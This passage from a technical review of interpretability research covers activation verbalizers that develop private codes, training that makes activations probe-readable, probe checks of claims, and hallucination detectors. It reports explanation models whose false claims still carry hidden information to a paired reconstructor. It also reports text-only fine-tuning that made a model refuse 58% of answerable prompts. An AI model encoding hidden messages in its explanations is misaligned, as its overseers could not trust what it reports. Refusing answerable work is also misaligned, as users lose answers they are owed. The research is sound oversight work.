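The ordinary model's explanation had a reconstruction score of 0.94, even though the reconstruction hardly depended on the only correct word. "Paint" is the clearest sign of a code. The activation cannot contain Mia's later activity, yet the reconstructor depends on this word more than any other, so the word must convey something else. The RECAP model's "juggle" is a lucky guess, with a one in eight chance of being right.

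Ordinary models led to private codes in all five runs. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims exceeded the share of true claims by 0.30 to 0.80. Average reconstruction scores were still between 0.71 and 0.86.

Missing content alone does not explain the codes. In the marketplace stories, probes decoded some slots with 55 to 72% accuracy, but the verbalizer gave their correct values only 15 to 26% of the time. Even for the fully decodable slot, it gave the correct value in 44 to 96% of explanations, depending on the run.

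To check whether the codes were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen the verbalizer's output. On the slots with codes, the grounded share fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't just due to the new reconstructor being worse overall. The result was nearly the same with a reconstructor trained on differently phrased descriptions that shared only the slot words.

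No codes appeared in any of the five runs with RECAP models. New verbalizers stated the designated content correctly almost 100% of the time, and both reconstructors relied on it. Changing the reconstructor altered the overall score by about 0.003, compared with 0.17 to 0.38 for ordinary models. The autoencoders for both kinds of model had the same training, including the initial correct descriptions, so the difference comes from the target model.

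Dingeto argues that codes cannot form in RECAP because the head reads the activation directly, without any text in between. This is true of the head, but a verbalizer trained afterwards still communicates through text and could in principle develop a code. The example suggests a more specific reason why a code might not form. The drops for Mia, forest and compass add up to 0.98, almost the whole score of 0.99. If these three words account for most of the variation in the activation, a wrong word lowers the score a lot, and a verbalizer that starts from correct descriptions has little to gain by departing from them. An activation from natural text represents much more, so one designated word would probably matter less.

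Three further runs gave an unexplained result. Dingeto designated only some of the slots and expected codes to move into the others. No codes appeared there, even with a single designated slot, but the decodability of the undesignated content fell from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. All three runs used the same scenario and seed, so neither effect is well established.

### Codes in larger models

It is unclear how often such codes arise outside artificial stories. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their autoencoders for Claude models by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow over training. Denamganaï had a separate model rewrite the explanations from one released autoencoder. This worsened the reconstructions by 2.1% as much as substituting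 an explanation of a different activation did. Denamganaï concludes that the autoencoder's two models had not developed private conventions.

These tests are good at finding information hidden in phrasing or layout. They are less suited to finding codes like those in the stories, because a faithful paraphrase of "Mia is at the market" still puts her at the market. Both tests also score the rewritten text with the pair's own reconstructor, which would still decode it. Replacing the reconstructor, as Dingeto did, tests for such codes more directly.

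Some evidence suggests that false claims carry information in larger models too. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing true ones harmed reconstruction most, but removing false claims related to the text harmed it more than removing unrelated false ones. The false claims needn't be a private code, since even a wrong name can point any reader to the right subject.

Denamganaï found a different weakness in the released pair's reconstructor. It ranked the original explanation above one for another activation in all 320 comparisons, but when the alternative differed from the original only by a single false claim, it ranked the original higher just 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this result is hard to distinguish from chance. Denamganaï attributes the weakness to the training objective, which never compares a true explanation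 with a similar false one, and suggests adding such comparisons.

### Checking claims with probes

Dingeto also used the stories to test a simple form of oversight. A verbalizer made five claims about each of 400 held-out stories, and fresh probes read the same activations. The checker flagged a claim if a probe was more than 90% confident in a different value, and abstained if no value reached that confidence.

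| Model and slots | Claims | False | Flagged | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, before the tap | 1,200 | 733 | 27 | 63% |
| Ordinary, after the tap | 800 | 698 | 0 | 100% |
| RECAP, before the tap | 1,200 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| RECAP, after the tap | 800 | 706 | 0 | 100% |

All 27 flags were correct, but they covered fewer than 4% of the ordinary model's false claims about earlier slots. The probes' confidence was usually too low to check a claim. With RECAP, it was high enough to check every claim about those slots. None of these claims was false, so this run shows that the checker agrees with an accurate verbalizer, but not that it would detect a false claim.

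RECAP did not improve claims about slots after the tap. With eight possible values, guessing would produce about 700 false claims out of 800, and both verbalizers came close to that. They probably guessed because they were initially trained on descriptions of complete stories, which taught them to fill in every slot. The probes correctly abstained. The grounding test is more useful here, because on RECAP models the reconstruction hardly depended on these invented details.

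### How far the stories go

The templates make exact measurement possible but also make the task unusually easy. Each slot has at most 20 values, and every claim is a single word that a program can find by searching for words from a short list. Even the near-perfect verbalizers may depend on this simplicity. *Decodable but Not Faithful* studied models trained to keep their explanations consistent with the results of programmatic checks, and found that the training reliably made those results decodable. In its experiment on computer code, the explanations' structured claims were correct, but their fluent prose described unrelated algorithms.

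The story experiments are also the work of one author, with five main runs and a checker tested on one scenario and one seed. A revised version of the paper keeps the main results, and no independent replication seems to have appeared. In the closest later work, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) instead reduce false claims by improving the autoencoder, and they let it use activations from several layers and positions. They also report that long training can make the autoencoder worse at some auditing tasks.

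Reading several positions might also help with the faded slots in the stories. The word "forest" should be easy to read at the position where it occurs, even in an ordinary model. With RECAP, an auditor can read it together with the name and the object from a single activation, at a tap chosen in advance.

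## The same method on a pretrained language model: targets, cost and upkeep

Natural text gives a model much more to store than the stories do, so chosen content may be harder to fit in. Dingeto tested this on Pythia-160M, a model pretrained on about 300 billion tokens. Dingeto attached linear heads at layer 6 of 12 and trained the model on another 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Dingeto also trained a control copy without heads on the same text in the same order.

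### Two kinds of target

Both targets use a list of the K most common content words, which excludes words like "the" and "of". For the first target, presence, a head predicts whether each listed word occurred in the last 64 tokens, so every position has K yes-or-no labels. For the second target, identity, the head predicts which listed word appeared eight positions back. This is a single label with K possible values, and it applies only where a listed word appeared there, which is about 2% of positions when K is 64.

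A program can compute both labels exactly from the text, without manual labeling. Nobody needs an activation to find out whether a word occurred in a text they already have, so the words here stand in for content that is harder to look up.

After training, Dingeto fitted fresh linear probes on the first 80% of a held-out set of sequences and scored them on the last 20%. The earlier figures of 0.77 to 0.80 for an ordinary Pythia-160M are the control's average presence AUCs for two groups of the 64 words. The control's identity probe was right 11.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for uniform guessing among the 64 words. So linear probes on an ordinary Pythia-160M can roughly detect which words occurred recently, but they rarely identify which one stood eight positions back.

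### A target that a constant answer satisfies

Dingeto trained models with 8, 64 and 512 listed words. The plain presence heads failed with 512 words. With 64 words, they worked only when the heads' loss had a large weight w in the total:

| Heads (K = 64) | Weight w | Tax (nats) | Presence AUC | Identity accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | – | 0.77–0.80 | 0.115 |
| Plain | 1.0 | +0.064 | 0.95–0.97 | 1.000 |
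| Plain | 0.3 | +0.027 | 0.79–0.81 | 1.000 |
| Plain | 0.1 | +0.052 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.997 |
| Plain | 0.03 | −0.003 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.953 |
| Balanced | 0.1 | +0.010 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.991 |

The tax is the rise in the ordinary language-modelling loss compared with the control. Each of the four plain rows comes from a single run, while the tax in the balanced row is averaged over three seeds.

At weights of 0.3 and below, presence was barely more readable with the plain heads than in the control, though identity remained almost perfectly readable in the same models. The difference comes from how well a head can predict each one without using the activation.

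Take a word that is present 1% of the time. A head that starts out predicting 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.693 nats. It can lower this by learning its constant b alone and predicting 0.01 for every text. The loss is then

−0.01 · ln 0.01 − 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.046 + 0.010 = 0.056 nats

The head has cut its initial loss by 92% without learning anything about any particular text. Its yes-or-no prediction is always "absent", which is correct 99% of the time.

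The model can lower the presence loss for such a word by at most another 0.056 nats. With w = 0.1, that contributes 0.0056 nats to the total loss, while the language-modelling loss is above 3 nats. Dingeto also averaged the presence loss over the K words, so with 512 words of this kind, each word's share is about 0.00001 nats. The gradient that would make the word readable is tiny compared with the gradients from predicting the next token.

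Longer lists make this worse because they include rarer words. For a word present 0.1% of the time, the best constant prediction has a loss of only 0.008 nats.

Class balancing changes the weight of the rare label. Dingeto multiplied the loss on texts that contain a word by the inverse of the word's frequency, up to a maximum of 100. For the 1% word, the factor is 100. Always predicting 0.01 now costs

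−100 · 0.01 · ln 0.01 − 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 4.6 nats

The best constant prediction moves to about 0.5, with a loss of 1.38 nats, roughly 25 times the earlier 0.056. The head can achieve a lower loss only if activations differ between texts with the word and texts without it.

Balancing has an even larger effect on the head's gradient at the activation, (p − y)v. Among 100 texts, a plain head that predicts 0.01 pulls the one text containing the word towards v with strength 0.99, and pushes the other 99 away with a combined strength of 0.99. With balancing and a prediction of about 0.5, both totals are close to 50, so the signal separating the two groups is about 50 times stronger at the same w.

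A balanced head greatly overestimates how often the word occurs. This does no harm here, since fresh probes replace the heads after training. With the cap of 100, words rarer than 1% are still not fully balanced, but without a cap, a single occurrence of a very rare word could dominate an update.

Raising w to 1.0 also made the 64 words readable, but it scales the loss equally on texts with and without the word, so giving the same answer for every text remains nearly as good as before. Balancing gave a higher AUC with w at 0.1.

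The identity target doesn't need this repair. If the 64 words were equally common, a head that ignored the activation would have a loss of ln 64, or 4.16 nats. Even at w = 0.03, the weighted loss could fall by up to 0.12 nats wherever the label applies, about 20 times the possible reduction for a 1% word with the plain presence target at w = 0.1.

Targets should therefore be designed so that no constant prediction gives the head a low loss. A developer can check this before training by computing the loss of the best constant prediction and multiplying it by w. Making the content readable can lower the total loss by at most this amount. If the amount is very small, the developer should rebalance the labels or choose a different target for the same content. Dingeto warns that with a poorly chosen target, training can appear to succeed even though nothing has been decoded, so the final check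 still has to be a fresh probe.

### What readability costs

With 64 words and balanced heads, the increase in loss was 0.010 nats (95% interval −0.015 to +0.034). The data are compatible with both no increase and a rise in perplexity of about 3.5%.

With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, which raises perplexity by 15 to 22%. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) lists a loss of 3.395 nats for Pythia-160M and 2.896 for Pythia-410M, the next larger model in the series, on the same text. The increase with 512 words is 28 to 40% of the difference between those two losses, and the increase with 64 words is 2% of it.

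Part of the increase probably comes from interference, since 512 directions take up a large part of a 768-number activation. If so, a wider layer should hold the same list with a smaller tax. Dingeto tested only one pretrained model, Pythia-160M, so we don't know how the tax changes with model size, up to frontier models.

The table has only one run per setting, so we can't tell from it how the tax depends on w. The tax rises from 0.027 to 0.052 nats as w falls from 0.3 to 0.1, which is hard to explain except as noise. The difference between 0.064 for plain heads at full weight and 0.010 for balanced heads is not much larger than this rise, so it is weak evidence that balancing lowers the tax.

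The result does not depend on the exact choice of tap or head. A linear head at layer 9 raised the AUC from 0.77–0.79 to 0.95–0.98 and increased the language-modeling loss by about 0.01 nats. With a small nonlinear head at layer 6, fresh probes reached an AUC of 0.98–0.99, and the language-modeling loss increased by 0.09 nats. The nonlinear head could have lowered its own loss by extracting words stored in a nonlinear form, but the words became linearly readable anyway. It had no advantage over a linear head that would justify the added complexity.

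In the story experiments, designating some slots made the others less readable. But in all eight Pythia-160M runs with heads, fresh probes read words outside the list about as well as in the control.

### What happens when the heads come off

Developers rarely stop after pretraining. They go on to fine-tune a model on instructions, conversations or code, usually with a different loss. To see whether readability survives this, Dingeto removed the heads from the balanced 64-word model and trained it for 2,000 more steps on FineWeb, a collection of web text, with the language-modelling loss only. The control received the same training. At each checkpoint, Dingeto fitted new probes:

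| Fine-tuning steps | Presence AUC | Control | Identity accuracy | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 / 0.992 | 0.768 / 0.796 | 0.991 | 0.115 |
| 250 | 0.827 / 0.849 | 0.769 / 0.795 | 0.320 | 0.151 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 / 0.823 | 0.771 / 0.795 | 0.180 | 0.118 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 / 0.812 | 0.770 / 0.793 | 0.169 | 0.136 |

The two presence figures are for the two groups of words. After 250 steps, 72 to 81% of the gain over the control was lost, depending on the measure. After 2,000 steps, at most a tenth of it was left. Each step covers about 65,000 tokens, so 250 steps are about 16 million tokens, or 3% of the training that had made the words readable.

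When Dingeto repeated the fine-tuning on unused text from the Pile, the figures at step 2,000 were almost the same, at 0.790 and 0.811 for presence and 0.151 for identity, so the change of text did not cause the loss.

Drift can't explain this either, because the probes were new each time. Retrained probes did work after the updates that Duan studied, probably because they detected distinctions that the models had learned to represent without any heads, such as harmful versus harmless requests. Such content can be hard to remove even on purpose. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), fresh probes could still detect harmfulness throughout fine-tuning against a probe. The listed words were this readable in Pythia-160M only because a loss term required it, and nothing maintained that readability once the term was removed.

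Drift and loss can also occur together. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of an old probe for information given in the prompt fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe raised its accuracy to 0.792, recovering about half of the drop.

It is less clear what actively removes the words. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, is too weak, since at the settings Dingeto used for the further pretraining it would shrink them by about 0.2% over 2,000 steps. More likely, ordinary updates change the directions that hold the words so that they carry something that helps predict text. The listed words may be especially vulnerable because the model itself hardly seems to use the readable copy (discussed in a later section).

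Keeping the heads during fine-tuning can maintain readability. To save compute, Dingeto also tried applying the heads' loss only at every tenth step. At step 2,000, identity accuracy was 0.891 and the presence AUCs were 0.849 and 0.900, all roughly stable since step 250. Dingeto's description of this as retaining most of the decodability is true of identity, where 86% of the gain over the control remained, but for presence only 37% and 55% of the gain remained in the two groups.

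All the fine-tuning results, including the one with intermittent heads, come from single runs. Dingeto didn't measure how much the intermittent version raises language-modelling loss, so it is not known whether it raises the loss less than continuous heads do. Using the heads intermittently saves little computation, since a linear head is tiny compared with the model, but it does require fewer labels, which matters if people have to supply them.

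Restoring readability takes longer than losing it. In the original training at w = 0.1, the heads' identity loss was still near chance after 400 steps, whereas 250 steps without heads undid most of the result. Anyone who doesn't know about the heads and fine-tunes an open model trained this way would probably erase the designated content.

### What a new verbalizer makes of the readable words

Dingeto repeated the verbalizer test from the stories on the 64-word Pythia models. The verbalizer and reconstructor were adapters on a language model with half a billion parameters. They were first trained on correct descriptions, which named words in the 64-token window and the token eight positions back, and then went through two rounds of rejection sampling. The audit covered 400 held-out positions for each target model.

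| | Control | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Words stated | 406 | 252 |
| Share of stated words that are true | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Share of present words that are stated | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Share grounded (score drop above 0.02) | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Mean reconstruction score | 0.19 | 0.24 |

A word in the verbalizer's output counts as true if it occurs in the window. Across three seeds, 44% to 46% of the output words were true for the RECAP models, compared with 0% to 6% for the controls. The verbalizer output fewer words on the RECAP model but still covered more of the words in the window, so its higher accuracy wasn't just a result of outputting fewer words.

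More than half of its stated words were still false, which is a large improvement over the control but far from the near-perfect result in the stories. In each of the four released verbalizers that Lek and colleagues tested, more than 75% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The rates aren't directly comparable, because those verbalizers write free prose, whereas Dingeto's fill in a template with words from a short list.

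Dingeto concludes that the RECAP model states words more truthfully but that the private codes remain. The share of grounded words exceeded the share of true words by 0.42 in the control and by 0.33 in the RECAP model. This improvement is small and depends on how large a drop in the reconstruction score counts as grounding. With a threshold of 0.05, the gap is 0.23 for the control and 0.21 for the RECAP model.

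The low reconstruction scores may explain why the codes persist. Unlike in the stories, the explanations capture only a small part of the activation, so a false word can still raise the score if it happens to help the reconstructor.

Both verbalizers were wrong about 96% of the time when naming the token eight positions back. This error rate is not very informative, because only about nine of the 400 positions had a listed word eight positions earlier, and the verbalizer had learned to name a token every time.

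### Why the verbalizer lags behind the probe

A fresh probe on the same activations does much better than the verbalizers. When Dingeto set the probe to find the same share of the present words as the verbalizer did, about 80% of the words it reported were present, compared with 44 to 63% for the verbalizers, depending on the reconstructor and the seed.

The verbalizer might have been receiving the activation in a poor form, so Dingeto redesigned it to take in the activation at six positions instead of one, through a small nonlinear network. Dingeto also added a head that trained the verbalizer to detect which words had occurred. The words could then be read from the verbalizer's hidden state just before it began to write, with a score of about 0.80. The same head scored 0.03 on the control, which is chance. Yet only 56 to 63% of the words the verbalizer then wrote were true, so it had information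 that it did not put into words.

Several other changes failed to close the gap, including a reader six times as large, further training for reconstruction, a direct reward for true statements and training on explicit negative examples. Dingeto suggests that writing out many faint, overlapping signals one word at a time itself contributes to the gap, but this remains a hypothesis.

Ravulapalli and Chadha give a reason for caution about such gaps. Suppose a label Z is 0 or 1, and a model scores the two possible answers as 0 and Z − 2. The second score is −2 or −1, so the model always chooses the first answer and is wrong whenever Z is 1. But adding 2 to the second score gives Z exactly. A wrong choice therefore doesn't show that the information was lost before the output, because it may still be in the scores of the answers the model did not give.

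Dingeto's comparison partly addresses this. Varying how confident the verbalizer had to be in a word gives a curve of trade-offs between true words and missed words, and this curve lay below the probe's throughout. A decoder trained on all of the verbalizer's output scores might still do better.

A probe can also decode content that a model fails to report when asked about its own activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a linear probe identified the altered sentence in 98.3% of cases, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). In the finished base model, the probe was right in 99.1% of cases and the model in 89.6%. The content was therefore decodable almost from the start, and further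 training taught the model to report it. But when the researchers altered the activations at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model identified the sentence only 37.7% of the time.

More training also helped Dingeto's verbalizer somewhat. A stronger verbalizer and reconstructor, trained for longer, stated true words 57% of the time on the RECAP model and 15% on the control. In free text, Bazzani and Mossing substantially raised the share of accurate claims by adding a reward for factual claims for only the last 50 iterations of training. When they applied the reward throughout, the explanations became vague and full of hedges. A verbalizer can earn a reward for truth by claiming less, which doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular word was there.

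### Using the probe as the check

As in the stories, Dingeto used fresh probes to check the verbalizer's claims. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* gives further evidence that the reconstruction score cannot be used to check them. It describes a verbalizer that began its training on implausible statements and reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as ordinary ones, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use repetition as a rough guide, because claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens are more often true.

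On the RECAP version of Pythia-160M, a fresh presence probe ranked the verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the control. The check is therefore already useful on the ordinary model, and training for decodability makes it good. With a suitable threshold, the probe on the RECAP model caught 93% of the false claims, and 87% of the claims it flagged were false. Flagging every claim would have given a precision of about 56%, if the mix of claims was the same as in the verbalizer audit.

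The probe also remained reliable on the RECAP model, but not on the control, when explanations were altered so as to mislead the auditor.

The benefit covers only the words on the list. For claims about the next 64 words in the ranking, the probe's AUC was 0.66 on the RECAP model and 0.70 on the control, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor who wants to check another kind of claim needs a head for it, and therefore labels, before training begins. A program can generate unlimited labels for word occurrence, but an overseer is more likely to ask something like whether the model has just made something up. Someone would first have to establish the answer to that question for thousands of examples.

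## Hallucination detectors trained together with the language model

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they invent names, dates and references and present them as fact. Two groups had a second language model check thousands of responses for hallucinations, then trained models on the resulting labels so that the activations would separate fabricated text from the rest. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) covers facts about the world, while *RAGognizer* (Ridder, Lessel and Schilling, 2026) covers answers that should be based on documents in the prompt. Both groups added LoRA adapters to pretrained chat models.

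### Labels from a model that searches the web

Obeso and colleagues label entities, such as names, dates, quantities and citations, instead of whole claims. An entity occupies a definite span of tokens, so each token in the span can be given the entity's label, and a detector can flag the entity while the model is still generating text.

To collect text with many fabrications, the researchers asked models factual questions and requested as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, picked out the entities in each response and marked them as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Entities in the last two categories count as hallucinated. The full training set had about 25,000 responses from five models, including about 22,000 long ones. At roughly $0.70 per response, labelling the long ones would cost about $15,000.

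The annotator makes mistakes. A person who checked 50 entities agreed with 84% of its labels, though with so small a sample the true rate could be about 71% to 92%. For a larger test, the researchers rephrased Wikipedia passages and inserted 904 errors. The annotator caught 729 of them, or 80.6%. It missed the rest because it never picked out the altered text, and it correctly labeled every altered entity it did pick out. But it also marked 15.8% of the unaltered entities as fabricated. Most of the errors in the entity labels therefore seem to be true details marked as fabricated.

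The same annotator labels the test set, so the AUC measures how well a detector predicts the annotator's labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose 500 of 1,000 entities are fabricated. At the measured error rate, the annotator flags those 500 and another 79 that are true. A detector that gave every fabricated entity one score and every true entity a lower one would have an AUC of only 0.93, because it would score those 79 the same as the other true entities. If 30% of the entities were fabricated, its AUC would be 0.87. A probe can exceed these AUCs by learning which true entities the annotator tends to flag, such as obscure ones.

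*Grounding Probes* (2026) acknowledges that its own detector has the same problem. The test labels follow the same convention as the training labels, so the detector's score may reflect that convention. When Obeso and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 test responses, the AUC rose by about 0.01. The probes therefore don't depend on one annotator's habits, although two Claude models may share some habits.

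### The head and its loss

The detector is a linear head applied to activations 95% of the way through the network, at layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. It turns the activation of each token i into a probability p_i that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity.

In the simpler version, the model stays frozen, so the head is an ordinary linear probe. In the other, the researchers add LoRA adapters to all the layers before the head and train the adapters and head together.

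The detection loss has two terms, where CE is the cross-entropy:

L_probe = (1 − ω) · Σ_i α_i · CE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_s CE(y_s, max p_i for i in s)

The first sum runs over all tokens. A token inside an entity s has the entity's label y_s and a weight α_i of 10. Every other token has the label 0 and a weight of 1. Most tokens belong to no entity, so with equal weights these easy negatives would dominate the loss, much as they did for rare words in Dingeto's presence target. The low weight on other tokens also reduces the penalty for flagging a fabrication that the annotator missed.

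The second sum runs over entities and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. For example, an annotator might mark "born in 2002" as fabricated when only the year is wrong. If the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" get scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, their cross-entropies add up to 6.3 before weighting. Nearly all of this comes from the first three tokens, even though "born" and "in" are not wrong. The entity's term in the second sum is only 0.11, because it depends only on the score of 0.9. If the entity were true, the same scores would make this term 2.3, and it would fall only if the highest score fell.

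During training, ω starts at 0, so that every token provides an error signal, and gradually rises to 1, where the head can rely mainly on the most informative token.

When adapters are present, the total loss is

L_total = (1 − λ) · L_probe + λ · L_reg

L_reg is meant to stop the adapters from changing the model's outputs too much. It is either the ordinary language-modelling loss or a KL penalty. When the model is frozen, λ is zero because the outputs cannot change.

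### What the adapters add

For Llama-3.3-70B, Obeso and colleagues obtained these AUCs:

| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe, frozen model | Linear head, adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (mathematical reasoning) | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

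Semantic entropy is a standard measure of a model's uncertainty. For each entity in a long answer, the researchers sampled ten continuations of the text before it, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how spread out they were across the groups. The method can miss a fabrication that the model repeats across samples, and it needs ten extra samples for every entity.

On LongFact, replacing semantic entropy with a probe on the frozen model raises the AUC by 0.15, and the adapters add another 0.04. So the frozen model already held much of this information in linear form, unlike the identity of a word eight positions back in Pythia-160M. The adapters' gain is still useful, because it reduces the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from 13.3% to 9.5%, and at a false positive rate of 10% the detector finds 72% of the hallucinated entities instead of 65%.

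MATH has no labelled entities, so the researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. The adapters raised the AUC slightly but lowered the share of errors found at a 10% false positive rate from 69% to 65%. The detectors carry over to mathematics to some extent, but it is less clear whether the adapters help there.

Asking the model whether it hallucinated works less well than a linear readout of its activations. When Obeso and colleagues asked the two Llama models whether a sentence in their own long responses contained a hallucination, the answers had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.68. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question helped only a little. Dingeto's verbalizers also recovered less than a linear readout.

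Part of the adapters' gain may come from information that the frozen model already holds in nonlinear form. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes are poor at detecting the few fabricated entities in a long text, and replaces them with a small nonlinear network. Adapters in more than seventy layers can make such information linearly decodable, but they can also compute something the original model never did, and the AUCs do not distinguish between these two effects.

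### Detection and output quality

Adapters that serve only the detector damage the model's writing. Obeso and colleagues measured this on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | KL divergence | Win rate (%) | MMLU (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.0000 | 50.0 | 70.9 | 0.8535 |
| Adapters, λ = 0 | 0.1048 | 35.9 | 63.4 | 0.8938 |
| Language-modelling loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.0502 | 34.4 | 67.4 | 0.8938 |
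| Language-modelling loss, λ = 0.50 | 0.0610 | 47.2 | 72.1 | 0.8880 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.0506 | 32.5 | 67.6 | 0.8939 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.50 | 0.0046 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 0.8898 |

The KL divergence compares the adapted model's next-token probabilities with the original's, averaged over responses to requests from Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 compares the two models' answers on the same benchmark, so 50% means equal quality. MMLU tests general knowledge and reasoning. The AUC is for detecting hallucinated entities on LongFact.

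Without regularisation, the adapted model loses almost two in three comparisons and scores 7.5 points lower on MMLU. Adding a KL penalty with λ = 0.5 preserves 90% of the gain in AUC, cuts the divergence by 96%, and keeps the MMLU score within measurement error of the original. So for this model, most of the added readability does not require worse outputs.

The 52.8% win rate is not good evidence that the adapted model writes better than the original. The win rate was 46.3% with λ = 0.9999, where the detector's loss has almost no influence, so differences of a few points between these runs mean little.

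The language-modelling loss preserves the model's original behaviour less well than a KL penalty does. Raising the loss's weight from 0.01 to 0.5 restored most of the win rate but increased the divergence from the original model. This loss rewards the model for predicting particular training texts, and the model can get better at that by moving away from its earlier behaviour. A KL penalty, by contrast, is zero only when the new probabilities equal the old ones.

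Most of the adapter results in the paper use the language-modelling loss with λ = 0.01, which gave a win rate of 34.4% on the 8-billion-parameter model. The AUC of 0.905 for Llama-3.3-70B is therefore no evidence that hallucinations can be detected this accurately in the larger model while it still writes well. The smaller model's results suggest that a KL penalty would have little effect on AUC, but the researchers report the full trade-off only for the smaller model.

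A developer could also avoid the damage by generating text with the adapters switched off, then running the adapted copy over the finished text. This needs a second pass through the network and would give a better hallucination detector, but it would leave the model that wrote the text unchanged, so that model's activations would be no more readable than before.

### RAGognizer: detection and language in one loss

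In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and places relevant passages in the prompt, and the model is supposed to answer from them. A hallucination in this setting is any statement in the answer that the passages do not support, even if it is true.

Ridder and colleagues wrote questions about Wikipedia facts whose sources date from after 23 May 2024, too late for the four models they tested to have learned them in training. Half of the prompts include the passage with the answer. The other half include only similar passages without the answer, so the model should decline to answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared all 18,492 responses with their passages and marked the unsupported tokens. One person checked 100 responses, and the labels reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 95.4%. This check covered whole responses, so it does not measure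 the labels' accuracy on individual tokens.

The joint loss for the adapters and the detection head is

L = L_CE + λ · L_BCE

L_CE is the language-modelling loss and L_BCE is the head's cross-entropy, both summed over the tokens of the response. The researchers set λ to 1 throughout. Dingeto later combined losses in the same way for RECAP, but the head here is a three-layer nonlinear network. It adds 3.7 million weights to Qwen3-4B, whereas a linear head would add about 2,600.

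The head sits at the middle layer because earlier work had found hallucinations easiest to detect in intermediate layers. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that detection works best across a broad range of layers, from 40% to 90% of the way through the network. This range includes the layer RAGognizer uses and ends just before the one Obeso and colleagues chose.

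Joint training raised the AUC from 0.789 to 0.896 for separating hallucinated from grounded tokens at the middle layer of Llama-2-7B. For comparison, Ridder and colleagues fine-tuned models on reference answers without a detection head. This did not improve separability, and in Llama-3.1-8B it lowered the AUC to 0.737.

Other evidence on ordinary fine-tuning is mixed. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested linear probes on whole activations after parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which includes LoRA) and found no consistent gain in separating correct from incorrect answers. But the company Baseten reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-9B for two passes over 1,000 correct texts from one domain raised the F1 of a retrained linear probe from 0.75 to 0.89. Fine-tuning on text may therefore help when it teaches the model the domain in which the probe will be used.

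Higher separability does not always mean that a model represents truth better. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) fine-tuned five models on wrong answers, and the AUC of probes for honest versus dishonest conditions rose by 0.16 to 0.28. According to the paper, the probes may be detecting traces of the fine-tuning itself.

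### Fewer hallucinations

Joint training also changed what Llama-2-7B wrote. Ridder and colleagues report the overall refusal rates and how accurately the model chose between answering and refusing, and the last two rows of the table are calculated from these figures.

| Llama-2-7B (%) | Original | Text alone | Text and head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with hallucinations | 56.98 | 43.83 | 13.29 |
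| – answerable prompts | 43.02 | 60.89 | 15.53 |
| – unanswerable prompts | 70.94 | 26.78 | 11.06 |
| Answerable prompts refused | 10 | 58 | 4 |
| Unanswerable prompts refused | 36 | 75 | 87 |

Fine-tuning on text alone reduced hallucinations overall mainly by making the model refuse more, including on 58% of the prompts that it could have answered. Of its responses to answerable prompts, 61% counted as hallucinated. Since it answered only 42% of those prompts, some refusals must have counted too, presumably because they falsely claimed that the passages lacked the answer. The jointly trained model refused far more selectively.

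Ridder and colleagues attribute the improvement to the greater separation at the middle layer. This is plausible, since later layers could use a clear signal that evidence is missing to produce a refusal. But the two fine-tuned models may differ in their training texts as well as in the head. The text-only model learned from reference answers, while the joint loss, as they define it, applies both terms to the annotated model responses. They don't report a run trained on the same responses with λ = 0, which would isolate the effect of the head.

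The reduction was also much smaller in Qwen3-4B, which hallucinated less to begin with. Its hallucination rate fell from 5.57% to 3.59%, and there is no text-only version for comparison.

To find out how much the language task costs the detector, Ridder and colleagues removed the part of the network that predicts the next token and trained for detection alone:

| Training and tap | Qwen3-4B, AUC | Gemma-3-270M, AUC |
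|---|---|---|
| Language and detection, middle layer | 0.927 | 0.783 |
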